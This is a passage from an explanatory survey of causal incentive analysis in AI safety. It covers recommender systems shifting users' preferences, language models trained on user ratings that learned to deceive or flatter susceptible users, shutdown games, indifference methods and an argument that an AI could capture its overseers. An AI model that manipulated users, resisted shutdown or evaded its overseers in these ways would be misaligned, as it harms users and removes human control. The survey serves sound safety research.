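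A population of small neural networks learned to make the recommendations. Every ten steps, a procedure called population-based training replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Each network learned only from its immediate results, but a network that had made its users' tastes more predictable scored better when the procedure compared networks. The researchers therefore changed the comparison to score each network as if users' preferences had followed a baseline.

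They tried keeping preferences at their starting values, letting them evolve under random recommendations, and moving them slightly towards each user's favourite type of article at every step. In 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, with random recommendations doing marginally better than the others. Users' loyalty, which the researchers hadn't marked as delicate, changed about as much as before. Accuracy barely fell, and computing the new score added less than 15% to the training time.

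Users' preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows each user the same type of article, so it changes their preferences faster, whether or not training rewards it for doing so.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks. This is a fixed-state version of the same idea if the predictions leave out how posts affect users' opinions. Such a predictor would score an inflammatory post shown to a calm user at 0.2, so the recommender would choose a calm post.

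A predictor trained on ordinary click logs would score the inflammatory post at 0.56, because the logs include users the post agitated. The recommender would then go back to showing everyone inflammatory posts. Also recording users' opinions after they read a post would help developers avoid this.

### Hiding the incentive from the learner

Another approach leaves the incentive in place but tries to keep the system from learning to act on it. Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learning algorithm wouldn't pick up that behaviour even with unlimited training. They study auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system changes the data it later receives. A recommender causes this if it changes its users' interests or drives some users away. Training it only on immediate clicks may hide the incentive to make tomorrow's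 users easier to predict.

They tested this with a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns 0.5 more now, while cooperating earns 1 more at the next step. An agent trained only on its current reward should always defect, and agents trained with ordinary algorithms almost always did. Population-based training with a large population revealed the incentive to increase later reward, and agents often learned to cooperate even though each agent's own learning rule still used only the current reward.

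Q-learning sometimes revealed it without any population. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so the benefit of cooperating earlier tended to arrive when it was cooperating again, and the algorithm credited that benefit to the current action.

Krueger and colleagues rotated the agents among copies of the environment, so that when one agent invested in the future, another got the benefit. This brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training in most settings, but it didn't work well in the news simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated that test, rotation slowed preference drift at first but eventually increased it, because the networks became more accurate.

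Hiding long-term effects wouldn't help with the recommender in the worked model, because an inflammatory post changes a user's opinion and gets the click in the same session.

### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argue that developers should forecast how a recommender would change its users before releasing it. They train a neural network on past recommendations and clicks to infer users' preferences and predict how these will change. Developers can then test a new recommender on simulated users.

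Nobody can list every harmful change to users' preferences, so the researchers define two outcomes that they consider fairly safe and penalise departures from them. Preferences can stay as they were, or they can change as they would if users saw random recommendations, which the researchers use as an approximation to having no recommender. The training score adds up how well the recommended items suit three sets of preferences: the user's actual ones, the initial ones, and the ones that random recommendations would have produced.

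In the worked model, random posts would agitate 30% of calm users. For a calm user, an inflammatory post then scores 0.56 + 0.20 + 0.38 = 1.14 and a calm post scores 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.53 = 1.53, so the system chooses the calm post. The first term still rewards the system for agitating people, but the other two terms outweigh that reward.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who were more predictable when they had certain preferences, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift users toward those preferences. The table shows total engagement under each set of preferences, calculated from the simulated users' true preferences.

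| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Long-term, with penalties, trained on the learned user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

Optimising long-term engagement left users satisfied with content they would previously have got nothing out of. The penalties prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though a company whose revenue depends on engagement might disagree.

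The last row is the most relevant to practice, since developers usually can't experiment on real users throughout training. The learned user model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the combined score of the recommender trained on it without penalties, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

### Which baseline is legitimate

The penalties and the path-specific objective both depend on an assumption about how users would have changed otherwise. The table shows how much this assumption matters for a calm user in the worked model.

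| Training score | Calm post | Inflammatory post |
|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Path-specific, calm baseline | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Path-specific, random baseline | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Path-specific, inflammatory baseline | 0.56 | 0.56 |

If a site already shows everyone inflammatory posts, its operators might consider this normal and use it as the baseline. The two posts would then score the same for calm users, so the system could keep agitating them without lowering its score.

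Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, question whether any baseline is right in general. They model a person whose way of evaluating outcomes can change, and ask which version of the person should judge what an AI system does. In one example, Bob would rate his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 but, once he believes them, would rate each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them gets a positive total from the third exposure on, so it converts him.

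Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he already believed the conspiracy theories, the same rule would lead the system to keep him believing them, and to pull him back if he began to have doubts.

Serving a person's initial preferences can even mean changing that person. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike being one. A system that serves his present ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every step at −10. Using the preferences he would have had without the system doesn't help, because he would still have wanted to be a poet.

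Carroll and colleagues conclude that path-specific objectives like those of Farquhar and colleagues can still create "influence incentives". This doesn't contradict the theorem about such objectives, because the two papers define incentives differently. In Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, an influence incentive exists when every optimal policy changes how a person's preferences develop. Derek's case meets that definition, even though the system gains nothing from the change in his preferences. In the terms used for the recommender, the system has an impact incentive on his preferences but no instrumental control incentive.

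The 2024 paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. Even this rule requires designers to define "doing nothing", which Carroll and colleagues admit is difficult in practice. Designers also cannot identify the right answer from the mathematics alone. If Bob's story were about someone learning to enjoy exercise instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could be the same, but most people would welcome the influence.

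### The data that a baseline requires

After choosing a baseline, developers still have to work out what would happen under it. Ideally, the 2022 penalty would compare users with what they would have become if they could examine all the available content and choose freely. No such users exist, so Carroll and colleagues substitute random recommendations. In the worked model, these would still agitate 30% of calm users.

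The forecasts also require data from many different recommenders, because data from only one doesn't show how users react to others. The logs don't record preferences, so the researchers infer them from clicks by assuming a rule for how preferences lead to choices. They had 10,000 simulated histories of ten interactions each, and expect that real people, whose preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, would require much more data. When they gave the model a somewhat wrong choice rule, it still predicted preferences reasonably well. Its predictions of clicks got worse, but developers could detect that error in real data.

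### Harm without an incentive

A path-specific objective makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, that is, unlikely to change for the worse unless someone is trying to change it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a variable that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face many attempts to influence them. But stability is hard to prove, and the content that some users find most interesting may also radicalise them.

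Suppose the recommender gets a new kind of post that agitates 40% of calm users. This post gets 0.02 more clicks than a calm post, whatever the user's opinion. With a calm baseline, its path-specific score for calm users is 0.52, against 0.50 for a calm post. The system therefore shows the new post to every calm user, and the share of agitated users rises from 30% to 58%. This harm is a side effect, because the system has no incentive to agitate anyone.

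An impact penalty would prevent this. The new post actually gets 0.4 × 0.62 + 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.56 clicks from calm users. A penalty of 0.2 per changed opinion reduces its score to 0.48, so the system would choose the calm post. But impact penalties discourage posts that change people's minds with good arguments, so Krueger and colleagues often prefer removing the incentive.

### What counts as manipulation

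Whether the side effect in the last example counts as manipulation depends on the definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes four aspects of manipulation: incentives, intent, harm and covertness. A path-specific objective removes one kind of incentive, so the system no longer has a reason to change opinions in order to get clicks. It does not directly address harm or covertness.

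Other papers make these aspects central to their definitions or leave them out. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses intent to exclude accidental influence, and covertness to separate manipulation from persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as influence that exploits weaknesses in people's judgement, often covertly, whereas persuasion can work through reasons that people consciously evaluate. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) treats harm as a separate question, so an assistant that secretly steers someone towards a healthier choice can still be manipulating them.

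If the recommender labelled inflammatory posts "chosen to make you angry", its influence would no longer be covert. But if users reacted as before, the diagram, the click rates and the incentive to agitate people would all stay the same. An instrumental control incentive on opinions is therefore a reason to look for manipulation, but the analyst still has to decide which further conditions matter.

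### Assistants trained on users' ratings

Chatbot developers face the same problem if they train on ratings from users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process. They used 128,000 different conversation openings in four settings.

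| Setting | Why the ratings reward bad behaviour | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Users want approval for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip | Users can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success or steer users away from booking |
| Advice on a risky action | Users who go ahead have a good experience at first | To leave out the risks |
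| Political questions | Users like agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, developed it too. A training horizon of only one or two turns did not prevent it.

Williams and colleagues first simulated only users who rewarded bad behaviour. Because that is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, they then made only some users susceptible and gave the model background information about each person. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The recommender in the worked example would likewise gain clicks by learning which users are susceptible to inflammatory posts. Paid annotators are harder to target this way, because the model usually has no information about the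 person who will rate its reply.

Standard tests often missed the problem. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity changed little after training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched the original model's. Adding conventional safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

Williams and colleagues also used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the model learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter was less likely to remove these conversations.

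A causal diagram helps distinguish two problems in these results. In the booking task, the false claim gets a good rating because the user believes it. A path-specific objective could treat the user's belief as delicate and use an honest error message as the baseline. It would then score the claim as if the user knew that the booking had failed, so the lie would no longer raise the score. In the therapy-style conversations, the susceptible users want approval from the start. The chatbot can get a good rating without changing what they think, so this objective would leave its incentive intact, just as it would still let the recommender show inflammatory posts to users who arrive agitated. Removing that incentive requires a better measure of what is good for the user.

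This study used only simulated users, some of whom reacted unrealistically. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give similar ratings. They also point to a concurrent study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct.

A related problem occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Because the changes were made at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed on their own.

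Shen and colleagues tested ways to measure such influence on real people. They had 1,035 participants in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice and rate their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In some conditions, the researchers instructed the model to pursue a hidden goal, such as making the user more dependent on it. Scores from existing methods for detecting manipulative tactics didn't correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. Using language models to predict the change directly worked better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but some models consistently overestimated the change and others underestimated it.

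The hidden goals came from instructions, so the study doesn't show that training on ratings teaches a model to manipulate people. But it is relevant to the remedies. A filter for manipulative tactics may miss the conversations that change people most, and a penalty on belief change would be only as accurate as the model used to estimate that change.

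## Comparing alignment proposals by their diagrams

Researchers can use the same incentive tests to compare whole proposals for building safe AI. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives a diagram for each of the main proposals of the time. These proposals concern future systems that outperform people at a wide range of intellectual tasks, so many details of training are still open. But a proposal usually specifies who gives feedback and what the system should maximise, which is enough to draw a graph.

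The diagrams are easier to compare if the analyst asks the same questions about each one:

1. What does the system decide?
2. What number does training maximise?
3. Who or what supplies the feedback behind that number?
4. Which paths lead from the decision to that person or feedback, and from there to the utility?
5. If there is no such path, which assumption removes it?

### Learning from rewards or from people

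In plain reinforcement learning, the system sees the state of the world and chooses an action, which affects the next state, and the reward depends on the state. As with ordinary training in the MONA comparison, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on every later state. Any people in the environment are part of the state rather than a separate node. The diagram assumes a fixed reward function, so it leaves out the tampering problem that current-reward-function optimisation addresses.

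In reward modelling, people rate or demonstrate behaviour, and developers train a model on this feedback to compute the rewards. The feedback depends on what the system did and on what people prefer, so the diagram contains the path that gives the system an incentive to tamper with feedback. The diagram treats preferences as fixed, with no arrow leading into them. This assumption may be false for the post recommender, which can change what users think.

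In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and an AI system share an environment and a utility, but only the human knows the utility, so the system has to infer it from what the human does. Everitt and colleagues point out that people's preferences affect the reward directly in CIRL, whereas in reward modelling they affect it only through people's feedback. If agitated users rated every post higher, a recommender trained by reward modelling would gain by agitating them. A CIRL recommender would gain nothing from the higher ratings themselves, because ratings are only evidence of what users want, as in direct learning.

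The CIRL diagram still admits a control incentive on the human's later actions, since these affect the environment and therefore the shared utility. The incentive can be harmless. For example, a kitchen robot could gain by handing the cook a knife, because the cook would then finish the meal sooner.

For years, CIRL was hard to apply beyond small problems. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), AssistanceZero is the first scalable method for solving CIRL games, and it gave effective help in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

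### Answering questions

Other proposals limit the system to answering questions. In ordinary supervised learning, the correct label doesn't depend on the system's answer, so the system can't gain by influencing the label. But if developers score a forecast against what happens after people have read it, the diagram includes the path answer → world → score.

Suppose a system forecasts whether a company will fail within a week. The company has a 10% chance of failing if people read a forecast of survival or no forecast, but a forecast of failure would cause a panic that makes it certain to fail. A forecast of survival would be right 90% of the time and a forecast of failure would always be right, so training for accuracy favors forecasting failure, even though that ruins the company.

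A counterfactual oracle instead has to maximise the accuracy its answer would have if nobody read it. A forecast of failure would then be right only 10% of the time, so the best forecast is survival. The score no longer depends on what happens in the actual world, so the oracle has no control incentive on the actual world. The answer can still have side effects there, because people do read it.

Some questions, such as which climate policy would work best over a century, have answers that developers can't check in time. In debate, two systems argue for different answers, and the one that convinces the user gets the reward. The path statement → user's judgement → reward is part of the design, so the graph necessarily contains a control incentive on the judgement. The opponent is supposed to protect the user, since it gains by exposing false claims. Whether this works depends on how well the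 user can tell a good argument from a bad one, which the graph doesn't show.

In iterated amplification, a weaker system answers simpler sub-questions, and the user combines the results into an answer to the original question. Developers then train a stronger system to give that combined answer directly. In the next round, the stronger system answers the sub-questions. No path leads from the stronger system's answer to the combined answer that developers score it against, so the graph admits no control incentive on the user.

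The table shows the results of the control test on the arrows that Everitt and colleagues describe. It leaves out the system's own reward or score, on which all of these graphs admit an incentive.

| Proposal | Source of feedback | Control incentives admitted on | Assumption that removes a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | Fixed reward function | Later states | Actions can't change the reward function |
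| Reward modelling | People's ratings and demonstrations | Later states and the feedback | Actions can't change preferences |
| CIRL | The human's actions | Later states and the human's later actions | Actions can't change preferences, which determine the reward directly |
| Supervised question answering | Independent labels | Nothing else | Answers can't change labels |
| Forecasts scored after publication | What happens next | The state of the world | None |
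| Counterfactual oracle | What would happen if nobody read the answer | Nothing else | The actual world doesn't affect the score |
| Debate | The user's judgement | The judgement and the opponent's later statements | None |
| Amplification | Answers the user has combined | Nothing else | The new system's answer can't change the combined one |

A system with fewer entries in the third column isn't necessarily safer or more useful. Debate has more entries than supervised learning because it is meant for questions for which nobody has labels.

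### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that explains the world instead of acting on it. This "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the observations, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. They want to keep the intelligence, limit the actions to reporting probabilities, and eliminate the goals.

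A diagram can show whether the training objective is isolated from the world. The decision is the probability the system reports. If developers compute the objective from data that the system's answers can't affect, no path runs from an answer through the world to the utility. Publishing the forecasts and scoring them against later events would create such a path. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose asking for predictions about a world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect, which gives the same structure as a counterfactual oracle.

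A diagram can also show when surrounding software has made a system part of an agent. For example, a user could repeatedly ask a question-answering system what someone pursuing a certain goal would do, and have a program carry out the answers. The combined system would need a new diagram, with the program's actions as decisions and the user's goal as the utility. That diagram could admit control incentives on much of the world, even though the diagram of the question-answering system alone admitted none.

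Bengio and colleagues also want to use a Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another system's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. This creates the path agent's proposal → estimate of harm → permission → agent's utility. The agent could therefore gain by making a harmful proposal look harmless. To address this, Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

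Bengio and colleagues' other claims depend on more than the graph. They argue that every question has one correct probability according to the world model, so a perfectly trained system couldn't choose an answer for its effects. The graph doesn't show this uniqueness, because two objectives can have the same graph even if one has a single optimal policy and the other has many. They also acknowledge that a neural network would only approximate the optimum, and dealing with the resulting errors is part of their research plan. A diagram can't rule out that an imperfectly trained network has goals of its own.

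### The shutdown game

None of these proposals guarantees that people could stop a system that turned out badly. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study this problem with a type of diagram that Carey later calls a shutdown game. Its utility node is the human overseer's utility instead of the system's training objective, so that the analyst can judge any policy by how good it is for the overseer. The diagram contains the path

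first decision → request → second decision → shutdown → overseer's utility.

The first decision covers what the system does before the overseer chooses whether to request shutdown. The second is how it responds. Shutdown has its own node because that response may not determine whether the system shuts down. The system may have created other programs that keep running, or the overseer may unplug it.

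In the example, a chatbot's training rewards it for keeping users talking. The conversation has a utility of 1 for half of its users and −1 for the other half, and shutdown has a utility of 0 for everyone. The chatbot can manipulate users so that those who want to stop ask it to continue, and those who want to continue ask it to stop. It can then follow the request or do the opposite. The table gives the average utility for users.

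| | Follows the request | Does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Manipulates | −0.5 | 0.5 |

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Let H = 0 mean that the overseer requests shutdown and S = 0 that the system, including any programs it has created, shuts down. Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

- Obedience: the system always shuts down on request, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
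- Vigilance: the overseer requests shutdown whenever, given what they have observed, E[U | observations] < E[U_{S=0} | observations].
- Caution: shutdown wouldn't harm the overseer on average, E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the overseer is vigilant. Such a policy never gives the overseer negative expected utility. The proof divides the situations that the overseer might observe into two groups. In the first, shutdown would be better, so a vigilant overseer requests it and an obedient system complies, which gives the overseer the utility of shutdown. In the second, continuing is at least as good as shutdown by definition. Averaging over both groups gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and caution makes the right-hand side at least 0.

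Any two of the conditions can hold while the overseer is harmed:

- Without obedience: the chatbot doesn't manipulate anyone but does the opposite of what users request. It talks only to those who dislike it, for an average of −0.5.
- Without vigilance: the chatbot follows requests that it has reversed by manipulation. The result is again −0.5.
- Without caution: suppose the chatbot locks users' files and charges a fee worth 2 to keep them open, while losing them would cost 4. Continuing is worth −1 or −3, depending on whether the user likes the conversation, and shutdown is worth −4. A vigilant user has no reason to request shutdown, and the average is −2 even if the chatbot would obey.

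The conditions are sufficient for avoiding harm but not necessary. A chatbot that manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they request also earns 0.5, because it ends up talking only to those who value the conversation. Carey and Everitt call it shutdown aligned, meaning that it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not it follows the request. Shutdown alignment requires less supervision, but the user isn't in control. If users came to care only about having their requests followed, this chatbot would give them −1, while shutdown would still give them 0.

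A policy is non-obstructive if the overseer would do at least as well under it as under shutdown, even if the overseer's values and requests changed. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, as long as the change doesn't make the overseer less vigilant. This helps explain why the conditions are so strict. If a system would disobey even in a situation that never normally arises, some change in the overseer's values and requests would cause that disobedience to leave the overseer worse off than shutdown.

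Shutdown instructability doesn't rule out all manipulation. For example, a system could cure cancer and manipulate its overseer into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant overseer might still have no reason to shut it down. Staying vigilant may also require the overseer either to supervise the system constantly or to request shutdown so often that the system is of little use.

### What indifference methods achieve

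Reinforcement learning can reward a system for avoiding shutdown because shutdown ends its rewards. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, gives the system a compensating reward if the overseer requests shutdown. The compensation is set so that the system gains nothing by preventing or causing the request. At its first decision, the system therefore maximises E[R | H = 1], its expected task reward given that no request comes.

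Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, has the system prepare for both possibilities. It maximises

E[R | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)],

where Rˢ is a large penalty for failing to shut down. This is a path-specific objective that leaves out the system's influence on the request.

For example, suppose a system gets a reward of 10 from a task if it keeps running, and the overseer will request shutdown with probability 0.5. The system could distract the overseer, reducing this probability to 0.1, or build a helper program that adds 1 to its reward but ignores shutdown requests. The table uses a penalty of 100 for causal indifference.

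| First decision | Ordinary reward | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just do the task | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Distract the overseer | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Build the helper | 6 | 11 | −89 |

Ordinary training rewards distracting the overseer, and both indifference methods remove that incentive. But utility indifference still rewards building the helper, because the system plans as if no request will come. Causal indifference also scores the case where a request comes and the helper keeps running, so the system doesn't build it.

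Neither method gives the system a reason to keep the overseer informed. If distracting the overseer also made the task slightly easier, the system would do so under either method. Carey and Everitt give a similar example in which a system gets more task reward by manipulating its overseer. Under either method, the system manipulates the overseer, who then sometimes fails to request shutdown when it is needed. The overseer's average utility is −1/4, which is worse than shutdown. The system has no control incentive on the request, but it still affects the request as a side effect. Carey and Everitt's proofs that indifference can produce shutdown instructable policies must therefore assume that an indifferent system leaves the overseer vigilant.

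*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also questions whether a system should be neutral about shutdown requests. It drops the common requirement that a system must not cause such requests, because it might be better for a system to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

CIRL gives a system a reason to help the overseer give good instructions, because instructions are evidence of what the overseer wants. Carey and Everitt prove that a CIRL system is shutdown aligned under four strong assumptions: the system has learned the overseer's values, it controls whether it shuts down, it knows what the overseer has observed, and the overseer never requests shutdown unnecessarily. Earlier work found that CIRL systems may ignore people who give imperfect instructions. *The Oversight Game* describes a 2025 result by Garber and others that even a system with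 the right goal may resist shutdown if it has information the human lacks.

Carey and Everitt also propose maximising any reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. This method will find a policy that meets all three conditions if one exists. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the overseer's true utility, so developers would need to know that utility to apply the method exactly. If they knew it, they could train the system to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. In practice they would need approximations, such as using debate to keep the overseer informed, or penalising effects that are large or hard to reverse.

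Even an obedient system needs a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power works for a simple program, but it could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee that a system accepts correction, and proves this first for a one-round game. In that game, the system counts as shut down if it reaches certain states, so the guarantee depends on someone specifying those states correctly.

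### Human override as a cost

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a single-author preprint, argues that giving a system the goal of human welfare isn't enough to keep it from interfering with shutdown. The system's expected loss from being overridden is roughly the probability of an override times what the system would lose, so it can reduce that loss by making an override less likely. A system that maximises welfare has a strong reason not to kill its overseers, but it might still gain by influencing them so that they never use their veto.

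Clark then estimates how much the system would lose by exerting this influence. Suppose 1,000 of 8 billion people hold the veto, and the goal is the sum of everyone's welfare. Even if capturing these overseers destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only about one part in 8 million. Under Clark's assumptions, the system gains from capturing them if doing so recovers a larger share of the goal than this loss.

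The premises nearly determine the sign of this incentive. Clark considers only systems that treat their goal as settled and see no corrective value in oversight, and such a system can only lose from an override. The threshold depends on further assumptions, including that welfare adds up across people and that capture harms only the captured overseers. Another is that the ratio of the goal's highest attainable value to total welfare is one, which Clark admits is a stipulation without evidence. The argument doesn't show how often capture would be feasible, or whether trained systems treat their goals as settled.

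The argument is still a useful counterexample to the idea that a benevolent goal guarantees human control. In the shutdown game, a system that captures its overseers could be obedient and cautious but leave them without vigilance. Clark also identifies two kinds of system to which the argument doesn't apply. A system that expects oversight to correct its mistakes has a reason to preserve that oversight, and one with incomplete preferences, as in a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, may not treat an override as a loss.

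### What a clean diagram can hide

A proposal can look better in a diagram because its hardest step is inside one of the functions. The CIRL diagram has a direct arrow from the human's preferences to the reward, but the system can only learn those preferences through a model of how people behave. In another example from Carey and Everitt, a human wants one of three actions and reports which one, and manipulation changes the report in a predictable way. A CIRL system may do best by manipulating the human and then decoding the altered report. This earns more than 2/3 if the system is right about the effect of manipulation and −2/3 if it is wrong, while leaving the human alone and following the report earns 2/3 either way. The graph is the same whether or not the system's model of the human is right.

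The choice of nodes can also hide an incentive. Everitt and colleagues left the reward model out of their diagram of reward modelling to keep it simple, so feedback leads straight to reward. An analyst can use this diagram to test for an incentive to influence the feedback, but not for an incentive to alter the trained reward model directly. In their diagram of amplification, the weaker systems are part of the process that produces the combined answer, so the diagram can't show any incentives those systems have of their own.

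Sometimes the diagram omits the safety mechanism. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) presents an agent with a safety layer based on indifference and diagrams the agent and its environment. The paper concedes that the diagram fits an agent without the safety layer equally well. Both agents are drawn with the same nodes and arrows, and they differ only in how they compute their utility. A follow-up, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), says that drawing indifference methods proved much harder than expected, and suggests using two diagrams for some proposals to show the role of the machine learning system more clearly.

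Carey and Everitt represent indifference by adding a second copy of everything after the request, with the request set to a fixed value. The system's reward depends only on this copy, so no path leads from the system's first decision through the actual request to its reward. The diagram still includes the actual request and the arrow into it from the first decision. An analyst who drew only the copy would miss the system's influence on the overseer, including the kind that made both indifference methods fail.

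## Several agents: multi-agent influence diagrams and causal games

The incentive tests so far treat every agent except one as part of the environment. This works poorly for a proposal like debate, where each side's optimal policy depends on how the other side will argue. Game theory therefore replaces the optimal policy with a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to everyone else's. A game can have several equilibria, and an agent may do much better in one than in another.

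### Diagrams with several decision-makers

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) in the early 2000s. They follow the same rules as ordinary influence diagrams, except that each decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent. A MAID has only one node for each decision, whereas a game tree, the older way to draw a game, has a separate node for every situation in which an agent might have to decide.

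Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, use the example of a worker who wants a job. The worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. The firm's automated hiring system sees whether the worker has a degree but not whether the worker is lazy. The payoffs are:

- The worker gets 5 for a job. University costs a hard-working worker 1 and a lazy worker 2.
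- The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard-working worker. It loses 2 if it hires a lazy worker and 1 if it rejects a hard-working one.

The diagram has no arrow from the worker's temperament to the hiring decision, because the system can't observe temperament. There is also no arrow from university to the firm's utility, because the firm cares about a degree only as a sign of who is hard-working.

| Equilibrium | Who goes to university | Whom the system hires | Worker's average payoff |
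|---|---|---|---|
| No degrees | Nobody | Everyone without a degree; graduates with any probability | 5 |
| Some degrees | Half of hard-working workers, no lazy ones | All graduates and 80% of the others | 4 |
| All degrees | Everybody | All graduates; others with any probability up to 60% | 3.5 |

In the "some degrees" equilibrium, a third of the workers without degrees are hard-working. Hiring one of them gives the firm an average payoff of 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 2 = −1/3. Rejecting one gives the same payoff, so the firm is willing to hire 80% of them. At that rate, a hard-working worker gets 4 with or without a degree. A lazy worker would get 3 with a degree and 4 without, so lazy workers don't go to university.

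### Which decisions depend on which

To choose well, an agent may need to know the rule that another agent follows. Koller and Milch call a rule strategically relevant to a decision D if changing that rule can make a previously optimal rule for D suboptimal. Their graphical test for whether the rule at D′ matters to D has three steps:

1. Give D′ an extra parent that represents its rule.
2. Find the utility nodes that are descendants of D and belong to the same agent as D.
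3. Check whether D and its observations d-separate the new parent from those utility nodes.

If a path stays open, the rule at D′ is relevant to D in at least one game with that graph. Solubility, the earlier condition on what a single agent remembers, uses a similar check.

In the hiring game, the hiring rule is relevant to the worker because it determines who gets a job. The worker's rule is also relevant to the hiring system. Observing the degree opens the path worker's rule → university ← temperament → firm's utility, so what the system can infer about temperament from a degree depends on which workers choose to get one.

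A relevance graph has one node per decision, with an arrow from one decision to another if the first decision's rule matters when choosing the second's. The hiring game's relevance graph is a loop, so an analyst has to solve for both rules together.

*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2021) gives an example without a loop. Two self-driving taxis each choose between waiting outside an expensive hotel, where guests tip better, and a cheap one next door. They get fewer passengers if they wait at the same hotel. One taxi arrives early, and the late taxi sees where it stopped. The late taxi can pick the better hotel without knowing the early taxi's rule, but the early taxi's best choice depends on how the late one will respond.

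An analyst can therefore solve the late taxi's decision first, turn it into a chance node that follows the solved rule, and then solve the early taxi's decision. The same method works in larger games. Decisions that form a loop in the relevance graph make up one group, and the analyst solves each group after the groups it depends on. Hammond and colleagues implement this in PyCID, which converts each group with a loop into a small game tree and passes it to Gambit, a program for solving games. The size of such a tree grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observations in the group, so solving several small trees usually takes much less computation than solving one tree for the whole game.

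### Subgames and empty threats

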